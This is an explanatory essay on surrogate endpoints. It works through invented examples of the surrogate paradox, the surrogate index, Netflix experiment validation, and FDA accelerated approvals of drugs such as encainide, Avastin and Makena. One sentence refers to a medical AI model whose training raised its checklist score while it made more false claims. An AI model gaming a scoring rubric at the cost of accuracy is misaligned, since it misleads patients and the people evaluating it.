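Suppose a drug suppresses an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, and cuts the share of patients who have it from 40% to 10%. The risk of death is 10% with the arrhythmia and 4% without it. But the drug also strains the heart in another way, which adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Patients with arrhythmia | Deaths among them | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
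|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 40% | 10% | 4% | 6.4% |
| With the drug, as the surrogate predicts | 10% | 10% | 4% | 4.6% |
| With the drug, in fact | 10% | 14% | 8% | 8.6% |

The surrogate predicts that deaths will fall by 1.8 percentage points, but they rise by 2.2. Suppressing the arrhythmia does prevent 1.8 deaths per 100 patients, and the drug would save lives overall if its direct harm were smaller than that. Among patients who take the drug, those with the arrhythmia still die more often than those without it (14% against 8%), so a doctor who saw only treated patients would have no reason to doubt the surrogate.

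A trial that recorded deaths could reveal the problem if it were large enough. Among patients with the same arrhythmia status, the drug raises the death rate by 4 percentage points, so the proportion explained is (2.2 − 4) / 2.2, or about −0.8. It is negative because the drug's effect through the arrhythmia is opposite to its overall effect. A trial with about 30 patients per group has an 80% chance of detecting the change in arrhythmia, but the same chance of detecting the extra deaths requires more than 2,200 per group. In the smaller trial, we would expect about two deaths without the drug and two or three with it.

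Some drugs for irregular heartbeats have done this kind of harm, as Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recount in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. The medical model trained on checklists, described earlier, may be a similar case, because the training that raised its rubric score also led it to make more false claims.

### A cause that the surrogate and the outcome share

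The paradox can also occur when the treatment affects T only through S. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a streaming service that uses viewing as a surrogate for subscriber retention. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to stay subscribed, so the correlation between viewing and retention overstates how much viewing causes people to stay.

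In an invented version, half of the users have plenty of free time and half are busy. Heavy viewing makes users in both groups 5 percentage points less likely to stay, perhaps because they run out of things to watch.

| | Users with free time | Busy users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who watch heavily | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Heavy viewers who stay | 85% | 55% | 79% |
| Light viewers who stay | 90% | 60% | 66% |

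Across all users, heavy viewers seem 13 points more likely to stay, because most of them have free time. The service then starts playing the next episode automatically, which raises the share of heavy viewers by 10 points in both groups. Based on the surrogate, retention should rise by 1.3 points, but it falls by 0.5 points.

A shared cause can exaggerate an effect without reversing its sign. If viewing does help to keep subscribers, free time just makes the benefit look larger than it is. Bibaut and colleagues consider this a very common problem on subscription services.

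### Improving the surrogate in the wrong people

A change that increases average viewing could lose subscribers even if watching more makes every subscriber it affects more likely to stay. Suppose that 80% of subscribers are loyal and will stay whatever they watch. The other 20% are wavering, and each extra hour of viewing a month raises their chance of staying by 4 percentage points. A new home page leads loyal subscribers to watch two more hours a month and wavering subscribers to watch one hour less. Average viewing rises by 1.4 hours, but the share of subscribers who stay falls by 0.8 percentage points.

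A treatment can also improve S and worsen the outcome when changes in S matter more at some levels than at others. Suppose 50% of patients with low kidney function survive, 80% with medium function and 82% with high function. A drug moves 30% of all patients from medium to high and 10% from medium to low. If the levels are scored 0, 1 and 2, average kidney function rises by 0.2, but survival falls by 2.4 percentage points (0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −2.4).

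In this example, survival depends only on the level of kidney function, so all of Prentice's conditions hold. The error comes from averaging the levels as if each step between them had the same effect on survival. An analyst who instead averaged each patient's predicted survival would get the right answer.

### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term outcomes, the surrogates, into an index that predicts the long-term outcome, T. The method uses two datasets. The first can consist of ordinary past records, and the analyst uses it to fit a model that predicts T from the surrogates and people's background characteristics. The second comes from an experiment that has recorded the surrogates but not T. The analyst applies the model to everyone in the experiment and compares the average prediction for treated and untreated people.

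One of their examples is smaller school classes, with mathematics and reading scores as surrogates for finishing high school. Suppose smaller classes raise the mathematics score by 4 points and the reading score by 2. In past records, each additional mathematics point is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each additional reading point with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. The predicted effect on the graduation rate is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

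The prediction is right on average under three assumptions:

- **No confounding:** once the analyst adjusts for background characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would have done anyway. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same surrogates and background, the treatment gives no further information about T. This is Prentice's condition, applied to a set of surrogates.
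- **Comparability:** people with the same surrogates and background have the same distribution of T in both datasets.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy holds only if the treatment affects T solely through the surrogates and no unrecorded cause affects both the surrogates and T. Randomising the treatment doesn't guarantee either condition.

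Using several surrogates makes the assumption more plausible, since each may capture a path that the others miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks without creating any interest. Measuring the time people spend on the website as well as clicks should reduce the error. Athey and colleagues also suggest that using several tests could reduce the problem of teaching to the test.

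### When the assumptions fail

The two datasets can't reveal a failure. Neither of them records the treatment, the surrogates and T for the same people, and Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions then have no testable implications. They do work out how large the error would be. If only surrogacy fails, the error is the average, over the people in the experiment, of

(direct effect of the treatment at this value of S) × ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) / ρ(1 − ρ)

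Here ρ is the share of people who get the treatment, and ρ(S) is that share among people with a given value of S.

In the arrhythmia drug example, half of the trial patients took the drug, and the index was fitted on past patients who never did. The index predicts that the drug causes 1.8 points fewer deaths, but it actually causes 2.2 points more, so the error is 4 points. In the trial, 20% of patients with the arrhythmia and 60% of those without it took the drug, and with these figures the formula accounts for 3.5 points of the error. The other half point comes from a failure of comparability, because past patients died less often than trial patients with the same arrhythmia status, some of whom were taking the drug.

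The formula needs the direct effect, which the analyst doesn't know. If T can take any value and the analyst drops either the surrogacy or the comparability assumption, the data don't rule out any effect. If T can only be yes or no, they rule out some effects, but the remaining range can still be wide.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California, where a randomised experiment had followed people on welfare for nine years. They used one site, Riverside, as the new experiment and fitted the model on 13,725 people at three other sites. In Riverside, the programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the 36 quarters.

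| Quarters of data | Effect predicted by the index (points) | Average effect so far (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the nine-year effect, while assuming that the early effect would last would have led to an overestimate of more than 80%. The index did well, especially given that Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find while the other sites put more weight on training.

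This result calls for caution, though, partly because the nine-year average includes the six quarters that went into the index. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough and one would be far too few. The comparability assumption also failed a direct test at six quarters, even though the estimate was good. Without assuming surrogacy, the same data would have been consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. That seems the right response, because a single success could be luck.

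### The test at Netflix

Companies that run many experiments can check an index far more often. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 experiments in which Netflix randomly assigned members to different versions of its personalisation algorithms. The experiments included 1,098 new versions. For each one, the researchers used the first 14 days of a daily outcome to predict its 63-day average, and compared the result with the effect they measured directly.

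The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but always concluding "no clear difference" would have been right about 79% of the time, because about 79% of the directly measured effects were not statistically significant. The figures for launch decisions are more useful. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days and none turned out significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant benefit at 63 days.

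Missing a third of the good versions may be acceptable. The researchers calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the misses, and that two-week experiments could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra experiments cost little and that new ideas don't get worse as the company tries more of them.

This was a fairly easy test, however, because the surrogate was an early version of the outcome itself. The first 14 days made up more than a fifth of the 63-day average, and both estimates came from the same members, so they shared the same random variation in those days. All the experiments tested one kind of change to one product. The index may still be a good tool for Netflix, but the absence of harmful launches doesn't show that a surrogate of a different kind from the outcome, such as arrhythmia for death, would be as safe.

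Practitioners have run into these limits. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports their view that an early version of the outcome can work poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products and radical changes, and for revenue on platforms where it trades off against short-term engagement. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores an existing surrogate's reliability and looks for groups of users in which the surrogate fails. This could catch a case like the loyal and wavering subscribers if the company's data distinguish the two groups.

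### Learning from past experiments

Free time can make viewing look more valuable than it is when the service compares heavy viewers with light ones. The service can instead check whether past experiments that happened to raise viewing also kept more subscribers. Because the service assigned users at random in those experiments, free time can't explain a difference in how many stayed. Bibaut and colleagues use past experiments this way, and their approach is close to the trial-level method in medicine.

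Most experiments barely change anything, so chance can create a false association between the measured effects on viewing and on staying. Suppose one version's users happen to include more people on holiday, who both watch more and stay longer. Both measured effects then rise, even if the version did nothing. The same kind of chance association made a worthless surrogate look useful in the simulated screening trials described earlier, and adding more small experiments doesn't remove it. Bibaut and colleagues split each experiment's users at random, then compare the effect on viewing in one part with the effect on staying in another. Chance differences in one part are independent of those in the other, so the false association averages out.

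Their method can also allow for some effects that bypass the surrogate, if the short-term data include a good enough stand-in for them. But it assumes, roughly, that hidden differences between people don't change how much S matters, so it doesn't cover the case of the loyal and wavering subscribers, where an extra hour matters only to some. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also tries to deal with unrecorded shared causes.

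*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers built a new surrogate from past experiments. They compared the launch decisions that the new and old surrogates would have led to in 123 earlier tests. The new one did better, and Netflix adopted it. Judging a surrogate by its decisions makes sense because its errors do damage only when they change a decision.

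Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that the surrogate index uses patients' background characteristics, which medical trial endpoints generally may not include, partly because someone could use them to manipulate the result. They look for a formula that uses only measurements taken after treatment and whose treatment effect matches the effect on T for each type of patient. Matching only the average effect would be too weak a requirement, because an analyst could meet it by rescaling almost any single measurement that the drug changes. Their method still assumes surrogacy, which they note can fail when the treatment has direct effects or when intermediate steps go unrecorded.

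### Measuring the outcome in some people

If T is expensive rather than slow, researchers can measure it in a random sample and use the surrogate for everyone else. The simplest version is

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (true outcome − prediction) in the sample

Suppose 10,000 patients take the arrhythmia drug, and the predicted death rate based on the surrogate is 4.6%. Researchers follow up a random 1,000 of them and find a death rate 4 percentage points higher than predicted. Without knowing why the surrogate was wrong, they can add this difference to the prediction to get a corrected estimate of 8.6%, give or take about 1.7 points. This is clearly worse than the 6.4% expected without the drug.

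Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, connect this older statistical idea with the use of AI predictions in place of costly measurements, such as when a language model labels the tone of many texts and people label only a few. They add a step that uses the sample to recalibrate the predictions. With enough data, the result is never less precise than using the sample alone, even when the predictions are poor. But the gain can be small. In the arrhythmia example, knowing who has an arrhythmia barely helps predict which individuals will die, so nearly all the information comes from the 1,000 patients the researchers traced.

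Researchers can also choose whom to measure after they have seen the surrogate. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study a system that repeatedly chooses an action, observes a surrogate, and then decides whether to measure the true outcome, with a fixed number of measurements available. Their method measures the outcome more often when it would help to choose between competing policies, and when the surrogate leaves it most uncertain.

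Measuring some cases more often than others would normally bias the results, but dividing each correction by the chance of measuring removes that bias. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.6, the true value is 0.2, and the system measures such cases a quarter of the time. When it measures, it records 0.6 + 4 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −1.0, and otherwise it records 0.6. The average is 0.25 × (−1.0) + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.2, the true value. This works only if every case that matters to the choice has some chance of being measured. If a team never checked the cases where the surrogate looked good, it would never find out that the surrogate was wrong there.

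In simulations, choosing after seeing the surrogate led to better decisions for the same budget. On data from a video recommendation service, the advantage over a simpler rule first grew and then shrank as the budget increased.

### How likely is a reversal?

Where several past trials have measured both endpoints, researchers can put a number on the risk of the paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe measures that Michael Elliott and others developed from the trial-level method. They treat the effects on S and T in a new trial as a random draw from the same distribution as the earlier trials, and calculate the chance that the treatment improves S and worsens T. Once the effect on S is known precisely, the chance of harm is

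Φ(−predicted effect on T / typical prediction error)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the five invented trials in the discussion of validation, the prediction was −0.1 + 0.6 × the effect on S, with a typical error of about 0.1.

| Effect on S | Predicted effect on T | Chance that T gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2% |
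| 0.7 | 0.32 | under 0.1% |

The reader can also run the calculation backwards to find the effect on S that keeps the chance of harm below a level they choose. This resembles the surrogate threshold effect, which does not let the reader choose the risk.

A strong correlation between the effects on S and T doesn't make the paradox unlikely if most treatments have only a small effect on T, but relying on S can be safe even with a weak correlation if most treatments help a lot. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend the measures to groups of patients, because the risk in one group can be higher than the average. If the benefit is 0.1 smaller in older patients whatever the effect on S, a treatment with an effect of 0.5 on S has a 16% chance of harming them, instead of 2%.

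Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. Nobody can see how the same patient would have done both with and without the drug, so they consider a range of ways the two results might be related and rate the surrogate by the worst one. When the data don't rule out S and T moving in opposite directions, the rating shrinks toward zero, which signals that S shouldn't be relied on. The drawback is that the method also makes less use of good surrogates. Their real example used the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years, which is again an early version of the outcome.

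They also review other recent work on the paradox. This includes a 2025 study by Hsiao and colleagues of the paradox when a new study departs from the assumptions that link it to earlier ones, and a 2026 paper that gives conditions for ruling the paradox out, which researchers can assess from data. Such conditions are more useful than VanderWeele's questions when the data exist.

### Harm that nobody recorded

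Each of these methods needs data on T from old records, past experiments or a sample of the current patients, so none of them can detect harm to an outcome that nobody has recorded.

Suppose the arrhythmia drug also damages memory, and no trial or health record includes a memory test. The data would look the same if the drug had no effect on memory, so no analysis of the data can reveal the damage. Adding more heart measurements to the index might improve its predictions of death, but the researchers would learn nothing about memory. The worst-case method doesn't help either, because it applies only to the outcome the researchers chose. To detect the damage, someone has to suspect that the drug affects memory and then test memory in at least some of the patients.

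## Drugs approved on surrogates that failed

Regulators often have to decide about a new drug before the true endpoint (T) has happened. In the United States, accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug that improves a surrogate endpoint (S) and find out afterwards whether patients benefit. The FDA granted 278 of these approvals between 1992 and 2021. Some of the drugs saved a great many lives, but one that probably didn't work stayed on sale for 12 years.

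### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created its accelerated approval pathway in response to the AIDS epidemic, when the trials required for ordinary approval were keeping new treatments from people with fatal illnesses (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*).

A drug qualifies for accelerated approval if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition and improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The law doesn't define how likely that must be. A drug can also qualify by improving an intermediate clinical endpoint, which is a real effect on patients that investigators can measure before death or irreversible harm. The FDA considers how severe and rare the condition is and what other treatments exist. For ordinary approval, a company has to show clinical benefit or an effect on a validated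 surrogate.

In return for early approval, the company must run confirmatory trials, but for years the FDA had limited means of hurrying them. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. Congress changed the law at the end of that year. According to FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the agency can now:

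- require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves the drug
- set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date
- use a faster procedure to withdraw approval, for example if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently

Companies also have to report on their progress about every 180 days, instead of once a year.

Under the FDA's draft, a trial is underway if it has begun enrolling patients, has a suitable completion date and is making enough progress to meet it. The agency may require full enrolment before approval if it expects recruitment to be especially hard once the drug is on sale. It may also waive the requirement for some rare diseases. RAPS reports that, under a companion draft from December 2024, the agency wouldn't consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible. The FDA had not finalised that framework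 as of May 2026 (Clinical Leader, 2026).

### Nine drugs

People use "failed" to describe three very different results for a drug that improved a surrogate. The drug made patients worse, it did nothing useful for them, or nobody ever found out whether it helped.

| Drug and use | What it improved | On sale for this use | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide and flecainide, after a heart attack | Extra heartbeats | Until 1989 | More deaths |
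| Torcetrapib, heart disease | Cholesterol | Never | More deaths |
| Voxelotor, sickle cell disease | Haemoglobin | 2019–2024 | More deaths in a later trial |
| Bevacizumab, breast cancer | Time until the cancer grew | 2008–2011 | No proven benefit, more side effects |
| Hydroxyprogesterone, preterm birth | Births before 37 weeks | 2011–2023 | No benefit in a larger trial |
| Obeticholic acid, a liver disease | Liver enzymes | 2016–2025 | No benefit in a randomised trial, some liver injuries |
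| Aducanumab, Alzheimer's disease | Plaque in the brain | 2021–2024 | Never established |
| Eteplirsen, muscular dystrophy | A muscle protein | Since 2016 | Never established |

### Drugs that did harm

The clearest case predates accelerated approval. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, and they are more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The FDA had approved the drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones with symptoms, but *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes vigorous marketing and wide use for harmless extra beats. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989. So doctors and companies were relying on suppression of extra beats as a surrogate well beyond what the FDA had accepted.

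The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths. The investigators recruited 2,309 patients, gave each one a drug, and kept only the patients whose extra beats it suppressed, about 75%. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. This makes CAST an unusually clean test of the surrogate, because a drug had already suppressed the extra beats of every patient who was randomized.

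After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The final count in Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

These drugs can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and arrhythmia killed more patients on the drugs than on placebo (43 against 16). But other heart problems, mostly new heart attacks with shock, also killed 17 patients on the drugs and only 5 on placebo, and the investigators could not explain the excess. The surrogate also missed a treatment that worked. Maloney notes that beta blockers improved survival in similar patients, apparently not by suppressing extra beats.

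The results of CAST don't apply to everyone who took these drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors went on to avoid flecainide in many heart conditions that the trial never studied. Those doctors were also extrapolating from the wrong patients, though more cautiously.

Torcetrapib could have done much more harm if Pfizer had not measured deaths before seeking approval. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports on a trial of about 15,000 people. The drug raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" kind, by 25%. But 93 people died in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the comparison group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006.

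Torcetrapib's lowering of LDL is worrying because the FDA accepts LDL as a validated surrogate for heart disease, and other drugs that lower it do prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which may explain the harm. Validating LDL on earlier drugs couldn't rule out side effects that those drugs didn't have.

In sickle cell disease, abnormal haemoglobin deforms red blood cells, which break down early and block small vessels. The FDA gave voxelotor (Oxbryta), a treatment for the disease, accelerated approval in November 2019 after a trial with 274 patients. Haemoglobin rose by more than 1 gram per decilitre of blood in 51% of patients on the higher dose, compared with 7% on placebo. The trial did not show a clear reduction in the attacks of pain that bring patients to hospital.

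In a later trial of 236 children at raised risk of stroke, eight died on voxelotor and two on placebo, according to the European Medicines Agency. Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2024, citing an imbalance in deaths and pain attacks. The cause of the imbalance is uncertain. Voxelotor makes haemoglobin hold its oxygen more tightly, so a patient's haemoglobin can rise without a proportional rise in the oxygen reaching the tissues. The children's trial was meant to confirm the drug's benefit, but its main outcome was the speed of blood flow in the brain, which is another surrogate. The deaths came to light only because investigators record deaths in any trial.

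### Drugs that showed no benefit

Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. Its surrogate in advanced breast cancer was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. In a trial called E2100, adding Avastin to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel lengthened this time by 5.5 months but did not significantly change how long patients lived. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, but the agency approved the drug two months later, on condition that two other trials confirmed the result.

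Pazdur (2010) reports those trials' findings in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*. Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) give the survival figures in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*. A hazard ratio below 1 means that patients on Avastin died at a lower rate.

| Trial and chemotherapy | Extra time without progression | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
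|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 0.9 months | 1.00 (0.76–1.32) |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 months | 1.11 (0.86–1.43) |
| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.88 (0.69–1.13) |

Avastin delayed progression by a statistically significant amount in all of these comparisons, but the delay was much shorter than in E2100 and brought no clear gain in survival or symptom relief. The share of patients with severe, life-threatening or fatal side effects rose from 23% to 37%.

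The first trial, E2100, may have looked so good because the investigators stopped it early, after 357 of the 546 planned events. Pazdur points out that an estimate made at such a point is more variable and may be a "random high". A later trial of the same combination counts against the suggestion by Genentech, which makes Avastin, that the drug worked especially well with paclitaxel. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* reports that patients in that trial went 11.0 months without progression on Avastin and 8.8 on paclitaxel alone, a gap of 2.2 months. Patients on Avastin did about as well as in E2100, but the comparison group did much better.

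Kaltenboeck and colleagues relate the lack of a survival benefit to deaths caused by the treatment. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since Pazdur attributes the deaths of only about 1% of patients to Avastin, and Vitry and colleagues report similar rates of treatment-related death with and without it. Perhaps a delay of a month or two, seen mostly on scans, was too small to matter much.

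The results of both trials reached the FDA in November 2009, and the agency completed the withdrawal two years later. Around 17,000 women with breast cancer were taking Avastin when the FDA announced its plan to withdraw approval. At the public hearing in June 2011, survivors who credited the drug with saving their lives asked the FDA to keep the approval. One woman reminded the hearing of patients who had bled severely and said that "those people don't come to testify". Use of the drug for breast cancer had already fallen by 63% across 122 American practices just before the official withdrawal.

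Hydroxyprogesterone (Makena) took far longer to remove from the market. In a trial of 463 women who had already had a premature baby, 36.3% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo. The investigators stopped this trial early too, because the benefit seemed clear, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The FDA approved the drug in 2011, treating delayed birth as an intermediate endpoint that was reasonably likely to predict healthier babies.

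The larger confirmatory trial, PROLONG, found almost no difference between Makena and placebo. Among women on the drug, 11% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and 5.6% of the babies had serious complications, compared with 5.0%. Because the drug didn't delay birth, the trial couldn't show whether delaying birth helps babies. In CAST, the drugs had the intended effect on the surrogate, but patients died anyway. With Makena, the first estimate of the effect on the surrogate was probably wrong, or at least didn't hold for other women.

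PROLONG's results are hard to interpret, partly because the drug was already on sale when the trial was recruiting. American doctors regarded the injections as standard care by then, and few women would risk getting a placebo. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* reports that only 22% of participants came from the United States and 61% from Russia and Ukraine, and that their risk of preterm birth differed from that of the women in the first trial. Defenders of the drug could therefore argue that PROLONG had tested it on the wrong women.

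The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug's approval in 2020 and did so in April 2023. Fortune (2023) calls this the first time the agency had formally forced such a drug off the market. Avastin had earlier lost its breast cancer approval over its maker's objections, but it remained on sale for other cancers.

The confirmatory trial of obeticholic acid (Ocaliva), a drug for a chronic disease of the bile ducts, showed no reduction in deaths, liver transplants and other serious outcomes. A comparison with the records of untreated patients outside the trial did show a reduction. The company argued that patients in the placebo group had been able to get the drug from their own doctors, which would hide a real benefit. This is possible, but comparisons with outside records are much easier to get wrong than randomised ones. Some patients also suffered serious liver injuries. The company withdrew the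 drug in 2025 at the FDA's request, nine years after approval.

### Drugs whose benefit nobody established

Aducanumab (Aduhelm) clears amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its approval is strange because Biogen had already measured T, in this case memory and daily functioning, in two large trials. Biogen stopped both trials in 2019 because success looked unlikely. A later analysis with more data found that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, and no more slowly in the other.

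The FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval. The agency then switched to accelerated approval in June 2021, based on plaque removal, and three advisers resigned. The FDA already had results on the real outcome, but they were ambiguous, and it turned to a surrogate that gave a clearer answer. The usual argument for a surrogate, that patients can't wait for the real outcome, therefore didn't apply. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of the whole class of drugs until there was better evidence.

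Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked. Plaque removal may still have some value as a surrogate. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears plaque, slowed decline in a large trial, though only by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months.

Eteplirsen (Exondys 51) treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin. People with a milder form of the disease make a shortened version of the protein, typically at 10–50% of the normal level. Key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise the protein to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. In eteplirsen's trials, levels stayed below 1%, and patients did no better on a walking test. The FDA approved it in 2016 despite sharp internal disagreement.

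The drug's effect on the surrogate fell far short of the range where anyone had evidence of benefit, though the surrogate itself may have been sensible. The surrogate threshold effect, described earlier, would guard against approving a drug on so small an effect. Sarepta, the manufacturer, missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 it published trials of two similar drugs, which produced no significant difference from placebo in patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks.

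### How common are these failures?

A list of scandals is a biased sample, so the broader studies matter more. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) compared 84 trials that had a surrogate as their main outcome with 101 that measured something patients care about directly. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and lower numbers mean more benefit. The average was 0.51 in the surrogate trials and 0.76 in the others. Adjusting for differences between the trials hardly changed the gap.

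This doesn't show that surrogates exaggerate by that amount, because the two sets of trials tested different treatments. We should also expect a drug to affect what it acts on directly more than it affects survival, which depends on many other things. Still, a large effect on S usually doesn't come with an equally large effect on T.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017.

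| Status after more than five years | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still undecided | 7 |

Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit (longer survival or better quality of life) in a confirmatory trial, so the conversion rate overstates how often a benefit was confirmed. Of 48 uses converted to regular approval by 2023, 21 were converted on the basis of progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate.

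Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a similar result. A third of the cancer drugs that the FDA first approved on progression-free survival in those years and later converted to regular approval had shown no improvement in overall survival or quality of life. They also give reasons why this doesn't prove that the drugs don't work. Trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which is fair to the patients but shrinks the difference in survival. Some trials were also too small to detect a modest gain.

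### Surrogates that held up, and the cost of waiting

HIV was the reason for the pathway and the source of its best surrogate, the amount of virus in the blood. Drugs that keep this amount very low also prevent AIDS and death, because the virus causes the disease. Trials of many drug combinations have confirmed this. People had learned from CAST to ask for that kind of evidence. Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs* reports that the statistician Thomas Fleming cited CAST as a warning at a September 1989 meeting on surrogates for AIDS drugs.

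Blood pressure was also a reliable surrogate in the large analysis of drug trials described earlier. It is useful because the benefit to each person is so small that only a very large trial can detect it directly. In the Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program, treatment reduced strokes and coronary disease from 2.71 to 1.87 per 100 people a year, so doctors had to treat about 120 people for a year to prevent one event. An unexpected side effect that harmed even one patient in 120 each year could cancel that benefit.

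Accelerated approval gave cancer patients earlier access to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia, and pembrolizumab (Keytruda), which greatly improved ten-year survival in advanced melanoma. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months per patient, including those who gained nothing.

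The case for fast approval depends on how patients fare without the drug. In CAST, 3.0% of the placebo group died, so a perfect drug could have saved at most 3 patients in 100 over those ten months. Encainide and flecainide killed nearly 5 in 100. Early in the AIDS epidemic, most patients were going to die of the disease, so an effective drug could save far more people than a bad one was likely to kill. It therefore makes sense that the law limits fast approval to serious conditions.

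It also depends on how quickly regulators correct their mistakes. Suppose a drug has a probability p of working. A working drug saves b lives a year and a bad one costs h. The gain from approving it early is then roughly

p × b × (years that patients would otherwise have waited) − (1 − p) × h × (years that a bad drug stays on sale)

With invented figures of p = ½, b = 2 and h = 1 for every 100 patients, and a wait of three years, early approval saves a net 1.5 lives if a bad drug is withdrawn after three years. If withdrawal takes six years, the net gain is zero. If it takes 12 years, as with Makena, early approval results in a net loss of 3 lives. Whether early approval is worthwhile for the same drug and evidence therefore depends on what happens after approval.

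### Late trials and slow withdrawals

Companies have little reason to finish a confirmatory trial quickly, because they can sell the drug in the meantime and a bad result would end those sales. Financial analysts estimated that losing Avastin's breast cancer approval would cost Genentech nearly $1 billion. Patients also have less reason to join a trial when they can get the drug without one, as the makers of Makena discovered. Avastin's trials avoided this problem because they had already begun when the FDA approved the drug, and they produced results in less than two years. This is the best argument for the rule that confirmatory trials should be underway before approval.

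Withdrawal has become faster and more common. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 after that, mostly with the companies' agreement. Only three companies had ever contested a proposed withdrawal. The time from proposal to removal was 11 months for Avastin, 30 for Makena, and seven for Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma drug that went through the new procedure. The 2022 law doesn't fully explain the change, because the agency had started to review old approvals before Congress passed it.

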